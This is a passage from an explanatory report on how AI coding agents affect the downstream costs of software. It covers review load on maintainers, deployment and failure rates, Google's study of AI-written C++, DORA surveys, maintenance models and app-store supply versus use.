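Suppose the garden shop prints its receipts with a free library that a volunteer named Mina maintains in the evenings. Before agents, someone who wanted to change the library had to spend hours learning how it worked, which discouraged most people who weren't serious. Now a stranger can ask an agent for an improvement and send Mina the result without reading it. The stranger spends five minutes, but Mina may need an hour to discover that the change breaks receipts in another currency.

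Ben can ask Ana to explain her code, and Ana will still be at the shop when it fails. Mina may never hear from the stranger again. If she merges the change, she has to maintain it without extra pay or help.

Automated tests reject some bad submissions but leave many for Mina to judge. In METR's study, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. If strangers' patches are similar, she would have to read about two for each one worth merging, and a patch she rejects can take as long to read as a good one.

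A maintainer can protect her time by closing pull requests from strangers, accepting only changes she has agreed to in advance, or requiring contributors to explain how they tested their work. Each rule also discourages some people who would have become useful contributors. This is a particular concern for projects with one maintainer, since a newcomer may be the only person willing to take over later.

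Code review on public projects seems to be getting less careful, but AI agents may not be the cause. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents became active there. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same changes occurred among 228 developers in repositories without active agents, so Awan attributes them to a wider shift in software development.

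Some developers in the comparison group may have used AI privately, which would hide part of its effect. Still, the result is a reason not to blame agents for every careless approval, including those at the company that ordered the doubling. Awan did find that developers in the repositories with agents tested their work slightly more and wrote pull request descriptions that were 76.8% longer. A longer description can save a reviewer time if it explains the change well, but it also takes longer to read.

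## What it costs to keep more code running

After a team merges a change, someone has to deploy it, monitor it, fix it when it fails and pay for the computing it uses. Most of this continues for as long as the program runs. A team that merges twice as many changes will have more of this work, unless changes fail less often or failures become easier to fix.

### From deployment to the monthly bill

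The garden shop's operations engineer ran version 4.12, the one with the refund button, on one of its ten servers for an hour before installing it on the rest. This gradual rollout meant that a fault would reach only about a tenth of customers at first. To spot one, she compared that server's errors and response times with those of the other nine. Someone had to decide beforehand what to measure and which readings should set off an alarm.

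If errors rise, she rolls back the release by reinstalling version 4.11. This takes minutes if only the code has changed. If version 4.12 has already changed how the database stores orders, version 4.11 may be unable to read them. A rollback also doesn't recover money that was wrongly refunded.

Once the version is on every server, the shop needs someone on call at all hours. It also pays a monthly bill for servers, storage, network traffic and the logs used for monitoring.

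Monitoring a new version for an hour catches only the faults that appear within that hour. If customers press the refund button three times an hour across the whole shop, the server running the new version receives about one press every three hours. Ten presses would take more than a day.

The waiting also limits how many versions the shop can release. If each needs an hour to itself, the engineer can start at most eight in a working day. When agents produce more changes than that, she has to combine several in one version. If that version fails, she first has to find out which change caused the failure.

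Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled as its engineers used AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company responded by changing its testing, monitoring, rollback capacity and automated maintenance.

### Twice as many changes, twice as many failures

Suppose 5% of the shop's deployments cause a failure that somebody has to fix. The shop has five failures a month with 100 deployments and ten with 200, even though the code is no worse. If each failure takes four hours to repair, monthly repair time rises from 20 hours to 40. To stay at five failures, the shop would have to cut its failure rate to 2.5%.

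The rate can change. Before coding agents, many engineers believed that teams deploying more often also had more stable software. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) describes this as a core tenet of software measurement. One reason to expect this is that teams that deploy often can make smaller changes, which are easier to check and undo.

AI has not reliably made changes smaller, and changes grew at the company that ordered twice as many pull requests. A team that deploys larger changes more often may not get the benefit that earlier teams got from deploying small ones.

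### What happened to AI-written C++ at Google

Google has the most detailed evidence on how AI-written code behaves once it runs. Tran and colleagues followed 3.52 million code changes in all the company's main languages from April 2025 to April 2026. They studied 10.46 million lines of C++ more closely, because programmers use C++ where speed matters and Google has good tools for analysing it.

As code was written, Google's tools recorded whether each piece of text came from a person or an AI tool, so the researchers didn't have to guess from the finished code. They could also follow individual functions into production, where Google measures how much processor time and memory each one uses.

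| Outcome | AI-written C++ compared with human-written C++ |
|---|---|
| Review threads the author had to resolve before submitting | 1.92 times as many |
| Time to merge | 1.19 times as long |
| Build failures | about 1.3 times the rate |
| Errors found by sanitizers | about 1.3 times the rate |
| Reverts | about 0.9 times the rate |
| Processor use after a year | about 5% higher, relative to the starting level |
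| Memory use after a year | about 8% higher, relative to the starting level |

Sanitizers are tools that watch a program as it runs and report errors such as reading memory it has no right to read.

The ratios for review, builds and reverts are unadjusted, and the AI-written changes were much larger, with a median of 89 lines compared with 33 for human-written ones. Larger changes have more places where a build can fail, so the 1.3 ratio is poor evidence that AI writes worse code line for line. A failed build is also a fairly minor problem, because it usually stops a faulty change before customers see it.

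The researchers compared processor and memory use in about 6,000 mostly AI-written functions and a similar number of mostly human-written ones, matched by how much people had edited them. Over the year, processor use rose to about 1.31 times its starting level in the AI group and 1.25 times in the human group, while memory use rose to nearly 1.36 times and 1.25 times, respectively. Both measures are shares of the whole application's use, so a general increase in traffic doesn't explain the gap.

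Differences in the code offer a plausible explanation. The AI-written code contained about twice as many loops and called standard library functions less often. Engineers have usually spent years making those functions fast, and a newly written loop can take more computation to produce the same answer. The AI-written code also had 1.39 times the rate of warnings about unnecessary copying and memory use. In C++, a program can often pass a list of a million orders between functions without copying it, but careless code copies the whole list.

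Code can have fewer reverts and still cost more to run, because engineers revert a change when something visibly breaks. A refund function that copies the shop's entire order list still sends the customer the right £30, so nobody complains or reverts it, and the server repeats the unnecessary copying every time the function runs. The automated checks and reviewers had also already made authors fix many of the faults that would have led to reverts.

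Reviewers did not reliably catch the inefficiency. Tran and colleagues found no clear correlation between the survival of inefficient code and either the length of a review or its number of rounds.

The extra cost matters far more to some companies than to others. Suppose functions written mostly by AI account for half of a program's processor use and need 5% more processor time than human-written ones would. The program's total use then rises by 2.5%. A shop that pays £400 a month for its servers would pay £10 more, which is trivial compared with the cost of an hour of Ana's time. A company with a million servers would need 25,000 more servers.

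The study can't establish that AI caused the difference. Engineers may have used AI more on functions whose workload was going to grow anyway. The data also combine early autocomplete with later agents, and the researchers could not separate the results by model, so the newest tools may do better than these averages.

Tran and colleagues also tested a remedy. They took 50 C++ functions with known inefficiencies, removed each function's body and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. When the prompt named the inefficiencies to avoid, the average number of efficiency warnings fell from 1.26 to 1.12, or 11.1%. The researchers argue that the weaknesses come largely from the tools' default settings and missing context, not from a limit on what the models can do.

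The test gives that argument only partial support. Each rewritten function scored 1 if it ran more efficiently than the original, 0.5 if it was equal and 0 if it was worse. The average rose from 0.294 without feedback to 0.385 with it, so even with feedback, the rewrites were more often worse than better. Google's tools had flagged the original functions as inefficient. The experiment took place outside production, so it doesn't measure how much a company would save.

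### AI use and stability in DORA's surveys

Google's results come from one company with unusually thorough automated checks. DORA, a Google research group, surveyed people across the industry every year until 2025. Its best-known measures are how often a team deploys, how long a change takes to reach production, what share of changes fail and how long it takes to restore service.

In 2024, DORA's survey of 3,000 people linked greater AI use to slower delivery and lower stability. TechTarget's *Google DORA* reports that a year later the link to slower delivery had gone, but the link to lower stability remained. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) describes the newer result as higher throughput, often with lower stability.

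DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, conducted between June 13 and July 21, and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. Of the respondents, 90% used AI at work and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive.

DORA's explanation is that AI increases the number of changes and exposes weaknesses later in the process. Google Cloud (2025) reports that teams benefited from AI when they got feedback quickly and could change one part of their software without disturbing the rest. Teams with slow processes and tightly connected systems saw little or no benefit.

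More changes alone would increase the number of failures, as when the garden shop's failures rose from five to ten, but the share of changes that fail would stay at 5%. If that share rises too, the changes may have become riskier, or the team's tests and reviewers may not have kept up. DORA's explanation covers the second possibility, but the first is hard to rule out with a survey.

The survey also relies on people's own accounts of their teams. It measures an association, so struggling teams may have turned to AI to catch up. And it describes an earlier generation of tools. In *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), the technology journalist Jennifer Riggins points out that 61% of developers in the 2025 report had never interacted with an AI agent.

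DORA will not run a 2026 survey to update these findings. It announced the decision around the start of September, according to Circei (2026), in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*, and said it wanted to work faster than a yearly cycle allows and do more qualitative and observational research. Its May 2026 report on the financial return from AI describes productivity falling for the first one to three months after adoption and then rising, according to DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026). The newest DORA survey on stability therefore predates most of the growth in agent-written code.

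### What newer records from software vendors can add

Companies that sell measurement tools have more recent data from their customers' systems. The most alarming figures come from Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which covers 22,000 developers. Incidents per pull request rose 242.7% and bugs per developer rose 54%. Faros AI's previous dataset showed only a 9% rise in bugs.

These figures are weaker evidence than Google's. Faros AI sells software that helps managers find such problems, and its customers are not a random sample of the industry. It also measured the rise in incidents across all pull requests, without comparing AI-written and human-written ones. Teams may have started recording incidents they used to ignore, or connected more of their alarms to the system that counts them.

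The incident figure is also hard to reconcile with other results. If the teams opened 36% more pull requests, as Chen and Stratton's firms did, they would have had more than four times as many incidents in total. Yet Faros AI also reports that its customers finished 66.2% more epics per developer, which is unlikely if they were handling four times as many serious outages. Many of the extra incidents were probably minor or newly recorded. Chen and Stratton, who did have a comparison group, found no significant change in bug reports per developer.

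*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, a 2026 article in CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit, describes more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. The share of runs that succeeded on the main version of customers' code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken main versions sooner. They were also running more checks each time, but most teams still weren't delivering faster.

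CircleCI also has a product to sell, and a successful test run doesn't guarantee that the program will work in production. But if its customers are at all typical, teams have learned to handle some of the damage that AI-written code was causing at the start of the year.

### When an outage can be blamed on AI

Some companies blame AI-written code for particular outages, including the company that began requiring senior approval for such code. They may be right about which change triggered an outage, but that doesn't show that AI made the outage more likely.

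Suppose an agent writes a refund report for the garden shop that reads every order in the database. It works in the tests, which use fifty orders. Ben approves the change without comment, and the operations engineer installs it on all ten servers at once because it is only a report. The production database has two million orders, and the report makes the whole shop extremely slow. Ana could have made the same mistake as the agent, and a realistic test or a gradual rollout would have limited the damage.

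The share of outages that involve AI-written code is also misleading by itself. If AI writes 70% of the shop's changes and is no more error-prone than people, about seven in ten outages should follow an AI-written change. With only ten outages, even nine following an AI-written change would be weak evidence that AI is more error-prone, because chance alone would produce nine or more about one time in seven.

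Most companies don't know who or what wrote each change. At Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, pull requests on the busiest weekdays rose from 30 to 70. One of its heaviest users of Claude Code had run 22 sessions in 30 days but had no commits marked as AI-assisted, because the signature was switched off. If a change by that person caused an outage, the records would list the change as human work. Google avoided this problem by recording authorship as the code was written, which is a good reason to give its revert figures more weight than a list of notable outages.

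### The machines that store and check the code

Besides running software for customers, a team pays for machines to store, build and test its code, and agents put more load on these machines too. Anthropic (2026) reports that this infrastructure became its main bottleneck because its engineers had built source control and automated testing for changes made at human speed.

Anthropic merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and reports over 30,000 a day for September. The September figure seems to be close to a record rather than an average. The company's chart, reproduced in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026), shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September, almost seven times the May average, and a peak of 30,401 on September 9.

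A machine needs a copy of the code before it can test a change. Anthropic's tests require about 25 million copies a day, or more than 800 for every change merged on the busiest day. A compressed copy is over 25 gigabytes, so sending full copies every time would mean moving more than 600 petabytes (600 million gigabytes) a day.

Anthropic's engineers concluded that Git, the program most teams use to store and track code, could not keep up. Seven people built a replacement called Scion, and the company finished moving to it within five months. In Coelho's interview, Riggins says that processor and memory use fell by a factor of 200 and that capacity for automated testing rose by 25%.

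So a small team removed much of a cost that grew with every merge. Few companies merge enough code to justify building their own system, and most leave the storage to a host such as GitHub, which must handle the combined load from all its customers' agents. Riggins expects many companies to look for something like Scion or build it themselves.

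## Why every line that is kept adds maintenance work

Besides paying for servers and on-call engineers, a team has to keep changing code that already works, as the garden shop did when the payment company changed its format. Customers got nothing new from that work, but without it refunds would have stopped.

### Kinds of maintenance, and technical debt

Engineers usually divide maintenance into corrective, adaptive and perfective work. In *Information Systems Development and Evolution*, Veld and Krogstie (2019) split perfective work into adding features and tidying code, because only the first gives users something they didn't have.

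| Kind | Purpose | Example at the garden shop |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | to repair a fault | stop the button from repaying customers who already got £10 back by email |
| Adaptive | to keep the program working when its surroundings change | switch to the payment company's new format |
| Perfective: features | to change or extend what users can do | let customers return one item from a larger order |
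| Perfective: other qualities | to make the program faster, clearer or easier to change | merge two copies of the same code |

Surveys generally count all four rows as maintenance, although adding a feature is more like writing new software. The other three rows cover the work a shop must do to keep the software it already has.

*Technical debt* means shortcuts in code that save time now but make later changes take more work. The agent's duplicate of the payment code would have become technical debt if Ben had approved it. A shortcut adds no work until somebody has to change the code, so it may never matter in a program that the shop soon deletes.

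### Lehman's laws

The computer scientist M. M. Lehman studied IBM's programming process in 1968 and then followed the growth of OS/360, the company's mainframe operating system. From this work came the laws of software evolution, which Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997), in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, list with their dates. The laws apply to programs that deal with a problem in the real world. Four of the eight bear most directly on maintenance:

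- Continuing change (1974): a program becomes less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it.
- Increasing complexity (1974): a program grows more complex as it changes, unless somebody works to prevent it.
- Continuing growth (1980): a program has to do more over time to keep its users satisfied.
- Conservation of familiarity (1980): developers and users have to keep up with what the program contains and does, and rapid growth makes this harder.

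The first law holds because every program contains assumptions about the world. Ana's refund code assumes a thirty-day limit, a particular payment company and prices in pounds. Any of these can change without warning. A larger program usually contains more assumptions, so maintenance tends to increase with the amount of code.

Lehman's laws are generalisations from a small number of systems. Lehman and colleagues added a financial transaction system that grew from 977 modules to 2,699, and they concluded only that it did not contradict the laws. Another of the eight laws is that the rate of work on a program stays about the same throughout its life, which looks doubtful now that a typical Anthropic engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024. The law about familiarity may hold up better, because Ben still needs time to learn what a module does, even if an agent wrote it in minutes.

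### Where the 60% to 90% figure comes from

Many books and lectures put maintenance at between 60% and 90% of a program's lifetime cost. O'Reilly's *The 60/60 Rule*, for example, gives an average of 60% and a range of 40% to 80%.

Such figures are older than the surveys people cite for them. The University of Central Florida's teaching notes, *Software Maintenance*, attribute a 1976 forecast of over 60% to the engineer Barry Boehm and warn readers not to rely on the exact number. Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins (1978) mention "rough estimates" of up to 75% or 80% of programming resources in *Characteristics of Application Software Maintenance*. To find out more, they sent a questionnaire to 120 organisations, and 69 replied.

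Lientz and Swanson's larger survey, from 1977, covered 487 American organisations. Staff spent 49% of their working time on maintenance and 43% on new development. The survey measured how departments divided their time, not what any program cost over its lifetime, but a University of Washington lecture slide, *Total life cycle cost*, presents the result as "at least 50% of the total life cycle cost".

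*Software Maintenance Costs* (Koskinen, 2015) lists eight estimates of maintenance's share of spending or effort, published between 1979 and 2000. Three give maintenance as a share of total software costs, three as a share of a company's computing budget, and two as a share of staff time or effort. The estimates range from just over 50% to more than 90%, partly because they measure different things. Both estimates above 90% come from magazines for computing professionals.

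Maintenance's share of the total work also depends on how long the program stays in use. If a program takes 1,000 hours to build and 200 hours a year to maintain, maintenance is 50% of the total after five years, 75% after fifteen and 90% after forty-five. Faster writing also raises the share. If an agent cuts the building time to 125 hours, maintenance is 89% of the total after five years, even though the total has fallen from 2,000 hours to 1,125. A high share is therefore not a sign that the code is bad.

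The most consistent figures come from surveys of Norwegian organisations in 1993, 1998, 2003, 2008 and 2013. Veld and Krogstie report that maintenance took 59% to 73% of the combined time spent on maintenance and new development. The 2013 survey, which covered about 270 organisations, was at the top of that range. About a third of the maintenance that year added new features, but 58 of the 96 systems that organisations were building were replacements for old ones. When Veld and Krogstie counted replacements as upkeep and new features as progress, upkeep took 65% of the time in 2013, compared with 44% in 1993.

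In all these surveys, managers answered from their own records or estimates, which can be badly wrong. In the 1978 survey, they put corrective work at 17.4% of maintenance, but only 49.3% of them said their answer rested on reasonably accurate data. *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories* (Schach, Jin and colleagues, 2003) examined the changes made to three programs: the Linux kernel, the GCC compiler and a commercial product. Between 53% and 57% of the changes corrected faults, depending on the counting method. The comparison is imperfect because operating systems and compilers differ from the business software in the survey, and a count of changes isn't a count of hours. SWEBOK, a guide to the field's accepted knowledge, nevertheless puts work other than fixing bugs at over 80% of maintenance effort.

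The surveys are good evidence that organisations with a lot of existing software spend more than half of their programming time on it. They are weak evidence for any particular estimate of maintenance's share of lifetime cost, and the 90% estimate has the least support.

### How maintenance limits the amount of code a team can keep

A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates what happens when writing gets faster and maintenance does not. A team has H hours a year and writes p lines an hour. Each line it keeps needs m hours of maintenance a year, not counting new features, and the team retires a share d of its code every year. If the team has S lines, maintenance takes mS hours and leaves H − mS hours for writing. The stock of code settles when the new lines only make up for the retired ones:

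p × (H − mS) = dS, so S = pH ÷ (d + pm)

Suppose the team has H = 10,000 hours a year, the work of about six full-time developers, and retires a fraction d = 0.05 of its code each year. It writes 10 lines an hour at first, and each line needs 0.02 hours (72 seconds) of maintenance a year.

| Case | Lines written per hour (p) | Maintenance hours per line (m) | Lines the team ends up with (S) | Hours a year left for writing |
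|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.02 | 400,000 | 2,000 |
| Writing eight times as fast | 80 | 0.02 | about 485,000 | about 300 |
| Half the maintenance per line | 10 | 0.01 | about 667,000 | about 3,300 |
| Both changes | 80 | 0.01 | about 941,000 | about 590 |

Writing eight times as fast lets the team keep only 21% more code. Even if writing took no time, the team could keep at most H ÷ m, or 500,000 lines, because maintaining that many would take every hour it has. Halving the maintenance per line would increase the stock of code more than writing eight times as fast does. But if the faster writing produced code that needed 25% more maintenance per line, the stock would settle at about 390,000 lines, slightly below the starting point.

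The team would not notice the limit at first, because right after the change it would write eight times as many lines as before. After a year it would write about two and a half times as many as before the change, and eventually only 21% more, as maintenance took up the hours the agent had saved.

The model leaves out a great deal, including review, release, operation and hiring. It treats all lines alike, although the shop's code for converting pounds to kilograms has needed no attention in six years and the payment code needs some every year. It also counts lines, not features, so a wordy program looks like a larger achievement. The maintenance work per line stays constant in the model, whereas Lehman's law of increasing complexity suggests that it would rise as the program grew, which would lower the limit. Real teams can also put maintenance off, so they may keep far more code than they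 can maintain and have failures and slower changes later.

### Is AI-written code harder to maintain?

Whether AI raises or lowers the limit depends mostly on m, the maintenance each line needs. Researchers have not measured m directly for AI-written code. Four studies give indirect evidence, but their results seem to conflict.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30% and a measure of code complexity rose by 42%, and both increases lasted.

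Most of the extra warnings came from the extra code. Once the researchers accounted for the size of each project, adopting Cursor had no clear effect on warnings. It still raised complexity by about 9%, which suggests that the new code was also somewhat harder to follow.

More warnings and complexity slowed later work, but not enough to explain why the gain in speed disappeared so quickly. Cancelling the gain would have taken roughly a threefold increase in complexity or a fivefold increase in warnings, according to He and colleagues. They think many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped using it. Projects did add more lines in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings. The model above also suggests that maintenance catches up over a year or more, not within two months.

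*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 individual commits that carried the mark of an AI tool, from 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars. The researchers ran automated checkers on the code before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Of the problems the researchers could track, 22.7% were still there in the latest version. Most were minor, such as an unused variable, but some would stop a program. In a popular web-scraping project, the agent Devin passed along a variable it had never defined, and the maintainer removed it 42 days later.

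Problems more than nine months old were about as likely to remain as those less than three months old. This suggests that developers fix most problems soon or not at all, although the mix of tools and projects also changed over that time. The study didn't compare AI-generated code with human-written code, so it can't establish that AI leaves more problems than people do. The researchers checked a sample of the reported problems by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms.

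The other two studies found no extra burden. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. The agents' files received about half as many changes as the human files in the first month, and the gap narrowed from the fourth month on. Over the whole period, the agents' files received 1,543 changes and the human files 1,695. Bug fixes made up 12% of the changes to agents' files and 17% of the changes to human files. Few changes can mean that the code is good, but the researchers point out that developers may also avoid code they find hard to understand, or that the code may be unused.

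A controlled experiment avoids that problem because participants have to change the code. In *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), developers added a feature to a small recipe web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. Then 75 other developers, nearly all professionals, each received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI. The median time was 136 minutes for the AI-assisted versions and 173 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The quality of the finished code was almost identical.

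The experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Its margin of error runs from 90 minutes saved to 38 minutes lost. It also took place in late 2024, when participants mostly used autocomplete and chat, and it tested one modest extension to a small program. An application that has grown for five years with an agent's help might be harder to change.

All four results could be true even if agents wrote code as well as people do. Suppose the garden shop has 100 files with two warnings each, and an agent adds 30 files of the same quality. Total warnings rise by 30%, as in the Cursor projects. Some of the new warnings are still there months later, as in Liu and colleagues' data. Each new file needs no more changes than an old one, and a new developer can extend it just as quickly, but the shop now has 130 files to maintain instead of 100.

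The code may still differ in ways this example leaves out. Improta and colleagues found that AI-written functions were about half as long as human ones, which seems to contradict the extra complexity in the Cursor projects. However, the models in their comparison wrote each function from a short description, whereas the human versions came from established projects whose developers had often spent years adding special cases. A short function may need those additions later, which would fit Sawada and colleagues' finding that new features accounted for 22% of the changes to agents' files and 15% of the changes to human ones.

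There is no clear sign that a line of AI-written code needs much more maintenance than a line written by a person. But there are more lines, so total maintenance work rises unless each line needs less work.

### How much maintenance agents do themselves

Agents could reduce the work that each line adds for people by taking over part of the maintenance, but they had taken over little of it in Sawada and colleagues' data, which end in January 2026. People made 83% of the changes to files that agents had created and 93% of the changes to files that people had created. These percentages probably overstate the human share because the researchers identified agents by the name on each commit, so they would have counted an agent's change as human if a developer committed it.

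Liu and colleagues also counted the problems that AI-marked commits removed. These commits removed 439,817 code smells (signs of code that is hard to maintain) and introduced 432,748, a very small net reduction. But they introduced about three security problems for every two they removed. Many of these were risky coding practices that an attacker could not yet exploit.

In one project, GitHub Copilot wrote code that passed a command to the operating system in a way that could let an attacker add their own commands if user input ever reached it. A developer later removed the risk with Copilot's help. Copilot can evidently both introduce problems and fix them, and the balance depends partly on whether developers mostly ask for new features or for repairs. The counts of fixed problems also include those that disappeared along with the code that contained them, so not every fix was a deliberate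 repair.

Adaptive maintenance may be the easiest part to hand over to an agent. When the payment company changes its format, the refund button should do exactly what it did before. An agent can rewrite the request, send the same hundred orders through the old and new versions in a test system, and compare the refunds. A similar check works for upgrading a library or moving to another programming language, as long as the old program still runs. Hobbyists who rebuild video games can also compare their version with the original. But the comparison can miss errors in cases it doesn't include, and an upgrade sometimes has to change what the program does.

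A security fix is harder to check this way because the program must behave differently afterwards, but only for an attacker. Somebody has to confirm that the attack and slight variations of it no longer work, and that ordinary customers can still log in.

In the Norwegian figures for 2013, adaptive work took up about 35% of maintenance time, not counting new features. If agents did all of it without taking any human time, m in the model would fall from 0.02 to about 0.013. A team that also wrote code eight times as fast could then keep about 730,000 lines instead of 485,000. This rough estimate assumes that nobody has to review the agents' changes, but most companies today require review. Even so, it shows that the argument's fourth premise, that kept code continues to need work, can remain true while the amount of work falls considerably.

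### Regenerating code instead of maintaining it

A more radical proposal is to stop maintaining code and regenerate it from a description whenever something has to change. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes keeping the specification, a precise account of what a program should do, as the lasting reference. Agents derive the code and tests from it, and the code becomes an intermediate product. The paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how well the method works.

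In the model, maintaining a line takes 0.02 hours a year. Rewriting it takes 0.1 hours at ten lines an hour, but only 0.0125 hours at eighty. The team with the agent could therefore rewrite all its code every year in less time than it would spend on maintenance, if nobody had to check the new version. If checking takes 0.01 hours a line, the total rises to 0.0225 hours and maintenance takes less time. The choice depends far more on how long checking takes than on any further gain in writing speed.

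Organisations already replace software, but slowly. In the 2013 Norwegian survey, they were replacing 13% of their main systems, which were nine years old on average. The burden of maintaining the old system was one of the two most important reasons for replacing it. Replacements should become more common as code takes less effort to write, which would mean a higher d in the model.

It often makes sense to regenerate a small program when its description is complete. Ana deleted her script for the forty unfinished refunds, and she can ask for another if the same outage happens again. A routine that converts pounds to kilograms would be just as easy to regenerate because a handful of tests covers everything it has to do.

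The refund button's code, by contrast, now contains a fix for customers who press twice and another for the customer who had already received £10 for a scratched spade. If the specification mentions neither, a regenerated button could bring both faults back. The new version must also read the orders that the old one stored, and other parts of the shop's software may rely on details of how the old version worked that nobody wrote down.

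A team can avoid this by adding every such discovery to the specification and the tests. Somebody then has to update both when the law, the payment company or the shop's own rules change. Lehman's law of continuing change also applies to them, because the assumptions that go out of date are now in the specification. A page of clear rules may be much easier to maintain than a thousand lines of code, but a specification detailed enough to settle every case can become nearly as long as the program it replaces.

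## Whether the additional software is used

A team can write, review, release and maintain a program that hardly anyone opens. The argument's fifth premise is that software use grows more slowly than software supply. App stores offer the best public evidence because they record when each app appears and give some sign of how many people try it.

### Release, use and value

People may not run a program after it is released, and those who do may gain little from it. Suppose the garden shop releases a free app that reminds people to water their plants. A thousand people download it, and it saves each of them one minute before they delete it, which adds up to about 17 hours. The shop also has a small stock-counting tool that only five employees can open. It saves each of them ten minutes every working day, or more than 180 hours a year in total. The stock tool is far more useful, even though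 the app has two hundred times as many users.

Economists measure what users gain as *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most a person would have paid for something and what they paid. If Ben would pay up to £5 for a weather app and gets it free, his surplus is £5. Surplus can grow without any growth in use. If Ben switches to another free app that also warns him of frost, and he would pay up to £8 for that one, his surplus rises by £3 even though he checks the weather no more often.

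### New apps and their first three months

Demirer and colleagues, who found large gains in code on GitHub but small gains in releases, also studied four places where people get software. They used repeated snapshots of the app stores' catalogues, so apps that a store later removed still counted. They added up the use of each month's new apps over the apps' first three months. Apple does not publish download numbers, so they counted ratings instead for iPhone and iPad (iOS) apps.

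| Store | New products per month | Total early use | Share with a very small audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 in April 2026 | roughly stable | under 10 ratings: from about 79% to 86% |
| Google Play (Android) | from about 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 in 2026 | roughly stable | about 100 downloads or fewer: a smaller rise |
| Chrome Web Store (browser extensions) | from about 5,000 in 2023 to about 13,000 in 2026 | falling, as it was before | under 10 downloads: from 18% to 31% |

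SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no acceleration in new projects. The researchers suggest that its developers use AI less.

AI agents are probably not the only cause of the increases. The number of new Chrome extensions began to rise quickly in 2024, before the first widely used agents, perhaps because extensions are small enough for autocomplete to make a difference. On Google Play, the number of new apps had been falling since 2020, when it was above 120,000 a month, so the recent rise is only a partial recovery. But total early use did not rise as much as supply in any of the three stores, so the average new app or extension got less early use.

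### Later figures from the stores

Android has since recovered further. Mobilegamer.biz's *Data digest* (2026) gives app and game submission figures from Mariusz Gąsiewski, a manager at Google. Google Play received 46,136 submissions in March 2025 and 111,047 in July 2026, while App Store submissions rose from 46,889 to 117,648 over the same period. Android's recovery is no longer modest, though some of the difference from the earlier count may come from submissions that never appear in the store.

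Google blocked more than 1.75 million apps from publication in 2025 for breaking its policies, according to Help Net Security's *Google cleans house, bans 80,000 developer accounts from the Play Store*. It also requires developers to verify their identity and test their apps. The number of new Android apps therefore depends on how strict Google is as well as on how many apps people make.

The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that the number of new apps on the App Store grew by 30% in 2025, to about 600,000, and then doubled in the first half of 2026, to about 560,000. At that pace, the full year would easily pass the record of about 890,000, set in 2016. The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026) reports that downloads grew by only 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first half of 2026, to 17.6 billion. MacStories' *App Store Chaos* warns that Sensor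 Tower has no access to Apple's sales data and extrapolates from data it collects itself. But the estimates would have to be very wrong for downloads to have doubled.

Worldwide app downloads were almost flat again in the third quarter, up 0.1% to 37.6 billion, according to *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Sensor Tower's data. Spending inside apps rose by 4.4%. Spending on generative AI apps rose by 103%, and ChatGPT became the world's highest-earning app for the first time. People are evidently willing to adopt and pay for new software, but much of the new spending went to a few very large products.

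These totals include both old and new apps, so new apps could have taken downloads from old ones without changing the total. Demirer and colleagues' figures, which count only new apps, make that unlikely up to early 2026. There are no equivalent figures for the many new apps that arrived that summer.

The additional apps also create work for the stores, even if nobody downloads them. Apple has people review apps and updates before publication, and in March one developer complained of waiting about a month. Apple replied that this app had needed extra technical review and that it reviews 90% of submissions within 48 hours. Apple has also started using AI to help with reviews, according to 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps*.

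### Why use has not risen with supply

The additional apps may be worse. People had much more reason to drop a doubtful idea when an app took six months to build than they do when it takes a week. Demirer and colleagues also point out that publishing an app is easier than testing and improving it until people want it.

The direct evidence on quality is mixed. In April 2026, *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store*, from the app review site MacStories, reported that the mix of good and bad apps submitted to the site had not become meaningfully worse. But developers who send their apps to a review site probably care more about their work than most, and the writer concedes that the site may be partly insulated from the worst apps.

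The apps may also be good but hard to find. Demand for apps is highly concentrated, whether measured by downloads or by use, according to *Economic Value Creation in Mobile Application*. People have limited time, and search results and recommendations have room for only a few apps at the top. A new app might fail even if an equivalent one succeeded in 2015.

An earlier change at Google Play shows that discovery matters. Google split its games into more categories but left other apps as they were. *The Effects of Consumer Search Costs on Entry* compared the two groups, using data from 2012 to 2014, to estimate the effect of making games easier to find. The number of new games rose by 33% relative to other apps, mostly because of niche types that had been hard to find. But the new games were worse on average, judged by user ratings and program size. Better discovery brought in more niche products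 and more weak ones, so the two explanations can both be true.

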